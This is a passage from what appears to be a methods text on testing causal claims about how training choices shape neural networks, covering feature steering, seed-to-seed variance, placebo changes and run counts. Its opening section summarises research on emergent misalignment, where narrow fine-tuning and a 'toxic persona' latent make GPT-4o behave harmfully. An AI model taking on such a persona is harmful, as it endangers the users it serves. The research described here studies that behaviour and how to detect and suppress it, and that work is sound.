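Researchers can also test a changed feature without copying anything, by *steering* it, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The best-known example concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find latents that became more active after GPT-4o was fine-tuned this way. They steered 1,000 of these latents one at a time to find which ones controlled the harmful behaviour, and limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

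Adding the direction of one latent, called the "toxic persona", to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is strong evidence for the mechanism claim, though choosing the best of 1,000 candidates can exaggerate the size of the effect unless the researchers measure it again on new prompts.

The evidence supports only a limited version of the training claim. Fine-tuning made the latent more active, at least on the texts tested. But the original model could already produce the behaviour from the direction, as with Kassem and colleagues' model organisms.

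The evidence for the mediation claim is suggestive. Fine-tuning strengthened the latent, and steering against it reduced harmful answers. But steering can push the latent well below its level in the original model, which might also suppress harmful answers that have another cause. A closer test would patch only this latent. On each text, the researchers would set its activity in the fine-tuned model to its value in the original model and measure how much of the misalignment disappears. They would then insert the fine-tuned model's values into the original model and measure how much misalignment appears. The two results could differ as much as the 30% and 4% for the confession feature.

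*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a better control for the training claim, similar to the descendant trained without confessions. It compares misaligned models with aligned models that were also fine-tuned, in medicine, law and computer security. It steers candidate features up in the aligned models to try to cause misalignment, and down in the misaligned models to try to reduce it.

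## Differences that arise when the same training is repeated

Networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds usually perform about equally well, but some of their behaviours and internal features may differ. Repeated runs of an unchanged recipe are therefore the comparison group for any claim about the effect of a training choice. Suppose the model fine-tuned on confessions admits 60 errors in 100 conversations, and the one trained without them admits 10. To judge whether the confessions caused that gap, the developer needs to know how much the number varies between runs of the same recipe.

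### Where the variation comes from

Besides random starting weights and a random data order, many training procedures include other random steps, such as flipping some images or temporarily switching off some neurons. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Chance also affects the training data in this case, because the model samples its answers at random.

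Computer arithmetic is a less obvious source of differences between repeated runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order of the additions can change with the hardware, the software or the way a batch is divided.

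In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 image classifiers for each. The results were almost the same whether they varied the starting weights, the data order, the image flips or only the low-level arithmetic. In each case, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, and two networks disagreed on about 11% of the test images. Varying all the sources at once did not noticeably increase either number.

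Changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced nearly as much variation over 100 runs as all the other sources combined. In one example, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data and by 10.42 points after the third, though the gap had almost closed by the end of training. Fixing the starting weights therefore does little to reduce variation if anything else can still vary.

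How much the variation matters depends on which outcome is measured. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their apparent advantage was mostly luck with particular images. The networks still made different mistakes. About 36% of them recognised one image and 61% another, and the share that recognised both was close to the product of the two, as it would be if recognising one image were independent of recognising the other.

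Repeated runs thus differed in their individual answers but very little in overall skill. Jordan also found two exceptions where runs really did differ in quality: fine-tuning a large BERT model and testing on images unlike the training data. Studies of model behaviour often involve both fine-tuning and unfamiliar inputs.

### How far a small change can spread

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured when during training a network is most sensitive to small changes. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small random change to the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order, the same random choices and exactly reproducible arithmetic, so any growth in the difference between the copies had to come from that change.

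To compare the final weights θ and θ′, they used the *loss barrier*, the highest value over α between 0 and 1 of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

Here ℓ is the training loss, and αθ + (1 − α)θ′ is a network partway between the two copies. If the barrier is near zero, the networks in between work about as well as the copies themselves, so the copies have reached much the same solution. A high barrier means they have reached separate solutions.

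For an image classifier, changing a single weight in one of two copies at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier between them. The same change after 0.5% of training had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Matching the neurons of the two copies did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably not just learned the same network with its neurons in a different order. Wider networks and a more gradual start to training reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it.

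An earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with this. When they kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let them vary, the final accuracies varied almost as much as before. But their runs kept receiving new random choices until the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The studies also used different measures, and two networks with no barrier between them can still have different representations and give different answers to individual questions.

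Networks are much more stable after long training, often by orders of magnitude, but not uniformly so. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers and found that stability depended on the pre-training task. More pre-training made these classifiers more stable, but this did not always hold for language models. On two of five tasks, BERT models fine-tuned after 2 million steps of pre-training had higher barriers than models fine-tuned after 20,000 or 200,000 steps. Longer pre-training also sometimes made OLMo, an open language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. A developer therefore cannot assume that two fine-tuning runs will produce similar networks just because they start from the same base model.

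### Placebo changes

In these experiments, the two copies differ only in the initial change, so that change caused the entire final difference. A researcher could correctly say that altering one weight caused a network to misclassify a certain photograph of a cat, but this is of little use because altering almost any other weight could have had a similar effect.

The same problem arises when a developer changes the training data and keeps everything else fixed, including the seed. The change caused the difference between the two networks, but an irrelevant change might have caused an equally large difference, in which case the developer can't learn anything from it about the content of the data.

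A *placebo change* disturbs the training without altering anything that should matter to the outcome, much as a dummy pill in a medical trial shows what happens without the active ingredient. The developer could shuffle the same dialogues into a new order, or replace some neutral dialogues with other neutral ones. Suppose the developer makes 19 such changes, each in a separate run, and compares every resulting network with the same reference network. If adding the confessions were another irrelevant change, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest of the 20 differences.

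The placebo should enter training at the same point as the real change and be of similar size. At the start of training from random weights, almost any change is enough. A fine-tuned model is more stable, so altering one weight would be too weak a placebo when the real change is thousands of new dialogues. Internal differences need the same check, because a crosscoder trained on two placebo runs may also find latents that appear specific to one of them, partly because of the crosscoder's own seed.

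Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used a placebo of this kind while fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. They rated their training examples for how well the reasoning was structured and trained a model on the best 15,607. It scored 69.5, the same as a model trained on the full set of 62,562. A model trained on the placebo, 15,607 examples chosen at random, scored 69.0. The results therefore give no reason to think that careful selection made up for having fewer examples, although with one run of each, the experiment cannot exclude a small benefit from selection.

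### Twenty runs of one recipe

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured variation in a behaviour very close to the one in the running example. They gave models a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended with an honest report of failure. Then they applied 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions but did not directly reward admitting failure. They repeated this second stage 20 times from the same starting model and collected 480 answers from each final network.

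The networks solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. The standard deviation of the share of failures admitted was 3.9 times that of the share of puzzles solved. Before reinforcement learning, the model had admitted 67.7% of its failures. Ten runs ended above that figure and ten below. A researcher with only one run could have concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model either more or less willing to admit failure, depending on the seed.

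Sampling noise explains little of the variation between runs. Each network failed on roughly 280 answers, enough to limit the noise to about 3 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 18.5 points. How admissions are counted matters more. The main measure was a search for certain phrases in the answers, and using the broadest alternative reduced the standard deviation to 11.3 points. Some of the networks therefore differed in how they worded an admission rather than in whether they made one, but a large difference remained.

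Other settings mostly gave similar results:

| Setting | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, number puzzle | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo 1B, number puzzle | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen 7B, number puzzle | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen 32B, told to report failures | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
| Qwen 1.5B, different learning algorithm (PPO) | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

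The larger models also varied a good deal in how many puzzles they solved, so the contrast was weaker for them. With PPO, the range of admissions was much narrower. Gemma and Phi models did not show the wide spread either, in small tests with three runs each. A new recipe could well produce such variation, but it won't necessarily do so.

To find the causes, Feng and colleagues first repeated a run five times with the same seed and numerical settings, and the results matched bit for bit. They then kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 answers when adding up the gradients. The six ways of dividing the batch would give the same gradient in exact arithmetic, but they round differently. Across the six, the share of failures admitted ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Switching to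 another model of graphics processor changed the share of failures admitted from 78.7% to 20.4%.

Exact repeats let the researchers observe the same run with and without a change, which largely removes what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Dividing the batch in a new way caused a difference of up to 66 points, although the change is an almost perfect placebo because it has no connection with admitting failure. The repeats also show why reproducing a result exactly is no evidence that it is typical, since doing so only produces the same network again.

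In another experiment, the researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times. The weights, optimiser state and data order were the same each time, and only the random sampling of later answers differed. By step 300, the ten networks admitted between 11.2% and 88.0% of their failures. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of admissions. The standard deviation in a typical test was about 10 percentage points. Among the original 20 runs, the ranking at step 150 barely predicted the ranking at step 300. The starting weights and the first half of training therefore did not determine how often the final network would admit failure.

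Feng and colleagues also examined where in an answer the networks began to differ. After a failed attempt, nearly all of them reached a point where a report could begin, but they differed in how often they then reported the failure. Inserting the paragraph break that came before reports in the training examples made reports more frequent and more consistent across runs. Adding a message that the answer was wrong had no further benefit. In this format, the variation seems to lie partly in how a report starts. The result does not show whether a network that did not report its mistake had detected it.

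### Why loosely constrained behaviours vary most

The reward pushes a network back towards solving puzzles whenever chance moves it away, but no similar force acts on the rate of admissions. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let u be a behaviour that training corrects and v one that it leaves alone, and let both receive a random push with standard deviation σ at every step:

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)uₜ + noise

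vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + noise

The pushes to v add up, so after T steps its standard deviation across runs is σ√T. The standard deviation of u levels off at σ/√(1 − (1 − c)²). If each step corrects a tenth of the deviation in u (c = 0.1), then after 300 steps the standard deviation is 17.3σ for v and 2.3σ for u.

Real training is more complicated, partly because the model learns from its own answers. If it happens to produce more admissions at one step, it trains on different text in the next steps. But the spread did grow, from 6.1 points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300.

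To check that the effect was not specific to admitting failure, Feng and colleagues trained networks on examples that sometimes included the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing to indicate when to use it. After reinforcement learning, some networks never used the phrase and others used it in up to 90% of answers. The researchers then marked each prompt A or B and trained the networks to use the phrase only after A. All 20 networks followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. Use of the phrase could therefore be among the most or the least variable behaviours, depending on how clearly training specified when to use it.

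In the running example, the confession dialogues directly specify when to admit a mistake, so the networks may admit mistakes at fairly similar rates right after fine-tuning. If the developer then applies reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, with a reward that doesn't depend on admissions, those rates could diverge again.

Feng and colleagues reduced the drift with a penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed answers. In 20 pairs of runs, the penalty lowered the standard deviation of admissions from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but the average hardly changed. Part of the reduction came from slower learning, since the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at the stage when they solved as many puzzles as the penalised runs. The main benefit of the penalty was the smaller spread, which would not show up in a treatment effect defined as a difference between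 averages or in a comparison of any single pair of networks.

### What recurs inside the networks

Some aspects of a network's mechanisms vary much less than others. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models for studying this, trained from ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. It reports that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that two networks can have the same mechanism in several senses. The parts may do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. A claim about a mechanism can hold across random seeds in one sense and fail in another.

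Trott tested the timing and depth of a simple kind of attention head, which attends from each word to the one just before it, in nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. These heads emerged at about the same time in all sizes, between roughly steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

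The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. So if two models were trained on different data and the head formed one layer deeper in one of them, a difference in seed could be enough to explain it.

The correlation of 0.99 overstates the agreement in timing, since any two curves that rise at about the same time correlate strongly. Trott also chose a mechanism that should be useful to nearly every language model, and measured only where the heads attend. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) went further by disabling heads that help a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, for instance by attending from "lamb" to "marinated". This made the model worse at the task, particularly in the smallest Pythia. They also used all of that model's seeds to repeat their analysis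 of when the heads develop.

The number of neurons that a network uses for a task can also vary. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to tell whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. All of them reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used activation patching to find the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer in each network. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

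The same method showed that, among language models with GPT-2's design that differed only in seed, some needed two attention heads to complete a sentence with the right name and others needed three. These counts depend on a success threshold, so a small shift can change them. In one model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of a single training run. Someone comparing one checkpoint from each of two training recipes could therefore mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the recipes.

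Directions in the activations also transfer poorly between seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) took three steering directions from one small Pythia model and added them, unchanged, to models trained with other seeds. The directions altered those models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they altered the original model's. This is plausible because separately trained networks use different coordinates. By contrast, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale organisation in models trained with four seeds, and smaller differences that it did not explain.

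Networks trained with different seeds can become less alike in their outputs during part of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models with different seeds. For the first 16 steps, the models were similar because each gave every word nearly the same probability. They became even more similar up to about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged rapidly, although every model was getting better at predicting text. The models began to use context during this period, which overlaps with the one in which Trott's attention heads appeared. A mechanism can therefore develop on the same schedule in several networks while their predictions diverge.

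After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, they were less alike at the end than at the beginning. We should therefore expect models trained on different data to disagree about rare words even if the difference in data has no effect on those words.

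### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested several changes to their Greek training data before they repeated one recipe with different seeds. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. They then calculated sample sizes for effects of up to 6.3 points, which is smaller than the difference a new seed alone could make.

To calculate how many runs such a comparison needs, let n be the number of runs of each recipe and σ the standard deviation between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, researchers count a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true difference Δ. For it to pass the threshold in 90% of experiments, Δ must be another 1.28 standard errors higher. So

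Δ = (1.96 + 1.28) σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²

The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. For a difference of 6.3 points, the formula gives 10.2, so each recipe needs 11 runs. For 3.2 points it gives 39.7, so each needs 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report these numbers, which are for 90% *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, a common choice, 0.84 replaces 1.28 in the formula.

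| Outcome | Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per recipe, 90% power | Runs per recipe, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek test score | 4.4 | 6.3 | 11 | 8 |
| Greek test score | 4.4 | 3.2 | 40 | 30 |
| Puzzles solved, Feng and colleagues | 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Failures admitted, Feng and colleagues | 18.5 | 10 | 72 | 54 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, and having to estimate it adds about one run per recipe.

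A bigger problem is that three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points could therefore take anywhere from 3 to 406 runs of each recipe. It is much safer to conclude that single runs are unreliable than to recommend a particular number of runs.

A developer also can't assume that the standard deviation across seeds will be the same for another recipe or another outcome. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, detecting a certain change in a measure of ethnic fairness took five seeds with 460 hours of training speech but one with 960 hours. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that training a language model on artificial sequences before ordinary text improved its average score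 by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds, so a few runs were enough for that outcome. But on a test of grammar, the effect of the same change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed.

In the Greek study, the seed also affected some measures much more than others. The models reasoned in Greek in every run, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that didn't follow the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos still defend only one effect on accuracy, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of recipe, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models.

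With only one run of each recipe, a difference must exceed 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) to be significant, and the standard deviation must be estimated from other runs. This threshold is 12 points for the Greek test and 51 points for admissions in Feng and colleagues' main experiment. If admissions varied that much between runs in the running example, even the difference between 60 and 10 would fall just short of significance. They probably vary less, because the confession dialogues constrain the behaviour directly, but only repeated runs could confirm this.

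Testing each network on more conversations would hardly help. If the standard deviation between runs is 18.5 points, a rate measured on 100 conversations has a total standard deviation of about 19.1 points. Using 10,000 conversations lowers it to 18.5, while averaging two runs with 100 conversations each lowers it to 13.5.

For an internal feature, the outcome may be whether it appears. Suppose the confession feature appears in all four networks trained on confessions and in none of the four trained without them. If the recipe made no difference and four of the eight networks had the feature by chance, a split this clean, in either direction, would occur in only 2 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 3% of the time. With three networks of each kind, it would occur 10% of the time. Three control networks without the feature are also weak evidence that the next one will lack it, since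 a feature that appears in 63% of such runs would be missing from all three about 5% of the time.

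## Training experiments that change one ingredient

To find out what a training choice does, a developer needs two groups of runs, called *arms* in medical research, that differ only in that choice. In the running example, the developer might fine-tune ten copies of the base model on dialogues with confessions and ten on dialogues without them, then compare the average strength of the confession feature in the two arms. The difference estimates the treatment effect for the recipe without confounding, because the developer decides which runs get the confessions.

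The developer should also decide how to measure the feature before looking at the networks. A researcher might instead search 10,000 features for one that appears in all four networks trained on confessions and in none of the four trained without them. If each feature appears in four of the eight networks by chance, about 143 features will show this pattern. Searching is a reasonable way to find candidates, but testing them requires new training runs.

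The measure must mean the same thing in every network. Fine-tuned copies of one base model roughly share their coordinates, so the developer can choose a direction in activation space in advance. For networks trained from scratch, the developer needs a measure that does not depend on coordinates, such as how accurately a linear classifier trained on each network's activations detects confessions. If all twenty runs start from the same base model, the result might not hold for another base model.

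### When matched seeds help

The developer can use a new seed for every run or give each run in one arm the same seed as a run in the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out what matching gains. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome across seeds, assumed equal in both arms, and let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes that share a seed. With n pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

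2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With independent seeds, ρ is zero, so matching multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. Given the standard deviation of 18.5 points that Feng and colleagues found for admissions, detecting a 10-point difference takes 72 runs per recipe with independent seeds. With matching, it would take 36 if ρ were 0.5 and 8 if ρ were 0.9.

Sharma tested this in an economic simulation in which a government learns to set taxes, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052 in the paired analysis. Without pairing, the interval ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into,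 and that the basic income only adjusts policy within that regime.

Matching seeds helps less when training amplifies small differences, because a change in the recipe can then drive two runs with the same seed as far apart as a new seed would. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, even a change in rounding had this effect, so matching seeds there would probably help very little. Fine-tuning a well-trained base model is usually more stable, so matching seeds can help more.

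When ρ is zero, matching makes an effect slightly harder to detect, because the analysis has fewer independent numbers to estimate the noise from. With three pairs, an effect must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.8 for three independent runs per arm. If ρ is negative, matching increases the variance.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ in their randomness, because the seed fixes a stream of random numbers but the recipe determines how the computer uses them. If the developer adds 1,000 dialogues and shuffles the longer list with the old seed, the original dialogues come out in a different order. The developer can keep the runs matched by fixing the order of the original dialogues first and then inserting the new ones.

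### One change that is really several

Suppose the original recipe has 20,000 dialogues and the developer adds 5,000 with confessions. One pass through the data then takes 25% more steps. If the learning rate falls gradually over the whole training run, it also falls more slowly. The developer could keep the number of steps the same by removing 5,000 of the original dialogues, but then the networks would also miss whatever they would have learned from those dialogues.

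A third arm can separate these effects. It adds 5,000 neutral dialogues with the same format, topics and length as the confession dialogues, in the same positions. The average strength of the confession feature might then be:

| Training data | Strength of the feature |
|---|---|
| Original dialogues | 0.2 |
| Original dialogues and 5,000 neutral ones | 0.3 |
| Original dialogues and 5,000 with confessions | 0.8 |

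Comparing only the first and last rows gives an effect of 0.6. The middle row shows that 0.1 of this comes from more training on dialogues of this kind and 0.5 from the confessions. The neutral arm also helps if the new dialogues replace old ones, because both arms then lose the same 5,000 dialogues, so removing them cannot explain a difference between the arms.

Neutral text is hard to choose because replacing an assistant's confession of a mistake with a neutral remark leaves an example of an assistant ignoring its own mistake. Training on 5,000 such examples might weaken the confession feature, and the comparison would then exaggerate the effect of the confessions. The developer could correct the mistakes too, but then the arms would also differ in how many mistakes they contain. Running both versions as separate arms would show whether the choice between them changes the result.

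### Blocking a mechanism during training

Researchers can also change the training objective to suppress a mechanism and see what the network fails to learn. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT predicts the word "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure*. They measured it by how often the best head for each relation picked out the right word. To measure grammatical ability, they counted how often the model scored the correct sentence higher in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

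In three ordinary runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly, and the grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. This order suggests that the structure makes grammatical ability possible, but some other development could have caused both. Among 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, those with more of the structure did not score higher on grammar. This is only weak evidence against a causal link, because all 25 had presumably developed the structure, and small differences in how much they had may not matter.

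To test the link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_words is the usual loss for predicting hidden words. The sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(i, j) measures the strongest attention between words i and j in any head. A positive λ penalises the structure, and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three networks for each setting, with these average results after 100,000 steps:

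| Attention structure | Loss on hidden words | Language understanding score (GLUE) | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Networks with the constant penalty never showed the clear jump in grammar. The final gap of 7 points is about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. These networks scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned a good deal of grammar without the structure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but a safer conclusion is that the networks needed it to reach the usual level.

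The penalty also made the networks worse at predicting words, so their grammar might have suffered from general damage. This explanation is less likely because the networks rewarded for the structure predicted words even less well, yet their grammar was as good as in ordinary training. Encouraging the structure also did not improve the final grammar score.

It is harder to rule out that the penalty affected something closely related to the structure. Grammatically related words are often near each other, and the penalised networks paid less attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause may be something strongly associated with the structure, but they note that when they shifted the time at which the structure appeared, the jump in grammar still came after it. Another arm that penalised attention between equally close but unrelated words would be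 a more direct test.

Such experiments give more direct evidence about mediation than comparisons of finished networks do. Disabling a part of a finished network shows that the network now depends on it. But the part may be a leftover from early training that the rest of the network has adapted to, which Chen and colleagues compare to the human tailbone. If researchers block the part from the start of training, the other parts can adapt to its absence. If the trained network still lacks an ability, learning that ability probably depended on the blocked part.

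In the running example, the developer could train with and without confessions, and with and without a penalty that keeps the confession feature at its strength in the base model. The number of admissions in a hundred conversations might be:

| Training data | No penalty | Penalty on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Without confessions | 10 | 9 |
| With confessions | 60 | 26 |

The confessions add 50 admissions when the feature can change but only 17 when it cannot, which suggests that 33 of the 50 depend on the change in the feature. The top row shows that the penalty does not simply make the model less willing to admit mistakes.

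The 33 points only approximate mediation. A network may find another way to learn a behaviour if the usual one is blocked. Chen and colleagues' penalised networks, for example, learned to use more distant words earlier in training. The experiment would underestimate the feature's role in ordinary training if the confession model found such a substitute, and overestimate it if the penalty also interfered with other things the model learns from confessions.

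### What counts as the same mechanism

An experiment on mechanisms also needs a rule for deciding whether two networks use the same one. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with 59 as the fixed number.

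The networks often represented the numbers as points on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa. Here w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k, called the frequency. Earlier researchers had found that such a network adds the two angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock* algorithm. It requires multiplication, because

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Attention can carry out this multiplication. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that seemed to use a different method, the *pizza* algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two inputs:

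cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this midpoint indicates the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 3 is opposite 9 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 3 + 9 from 2 + 8. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. One network was right 33% of the time when restricted to a single circle, compared with 91% for three circles.

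The two algorithms predict different scores for a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues varied the share of attention that was learned rather than fixed and uniform. As the learned share increased, the networks' behaviour changed fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. In one network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula explained about 75%. The researchers also compared how the scores responded to small changes in each of the two inputs' representations. The responses had a similarity of 0.99 in that network, as expected from the pizza algorithm, and 0.33 in a network with learned attention.

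This was a controlled change to the architecture, and all the networks compared had perfect accuracy. But Zhong and colleagues excluded networks that did not arrange the numbers in circles, about two-thirds of those with one layer. Some of the excluded networks appeared when little of the attention was learned, so the change in attention may have affected which networks were compared as well as the algorithm they used.

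McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract one. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows one to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10 itself. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and combining frequencies singles out one of them. With m frequencies k₁ to k_m and modulus n, the score of candidate c is roughly

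Σⱼ cos(2πkⱼ(a + b − c)/n)

The right answer scores m because every cosine is 1, while a wrong answer is unlikely to score highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of n. They found this slow growth in both types of transformer and in simpler networks without attention. They could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple sine waves across a wide range of training settings without reducing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated formulas.

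Members of the same group later went further, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape of each group's activations. In networks with either fixed or learned attention, the activations formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, even in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut shape instead, so the method can detect differences.

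The two types of transformer still differed. Across hundreds of networks, their neurons had similar but statistically distinguishable preferences for particular inputs. The types overlapped but differed considerably on Zhong and colleagues' measure of how the scores respond to the inputs. Attention may not be the only reason, because the networks with learned attention were also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero.

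Whether attention changes the mechanism therefore depends on the level of description:

| What the networks must share | Do the two types of transformer share it? |
|---|---|
| The same frequencies | Not necessarily, even within one type |
| The same response to changes in the inputs | Often not |
| The same shape in the first layer | Usually |
| The same abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

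*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found a similar pattern with seeds. Three networks trained to add modulo 53 all learned to represent addition as rotation, but such networks can differ in which frequencies they use and how many.

A more abstract description covers more networks but gives less detail about each one. The pizza formula predicts which sums a network will get wrong when restricted to one circle, but the abstract algorithm does not. Before comparing the arms, researchers should choose the level of abstraction that suits the behaviour they want to explain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that could help by estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Researchers also still use the older labels. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), for example,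 describes the pizza as an alternative to the clock, and the 2025 work as a unifying framework.

### Comparing learning algorithms instead of networks

Researchers often do not know in advance what a training choice will change. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding differences between two learning algorithms, where a learning algorithm is everything in the training recipe except the data and the seed. The method compares how each algorithm uses the training data, averaged over many networks.

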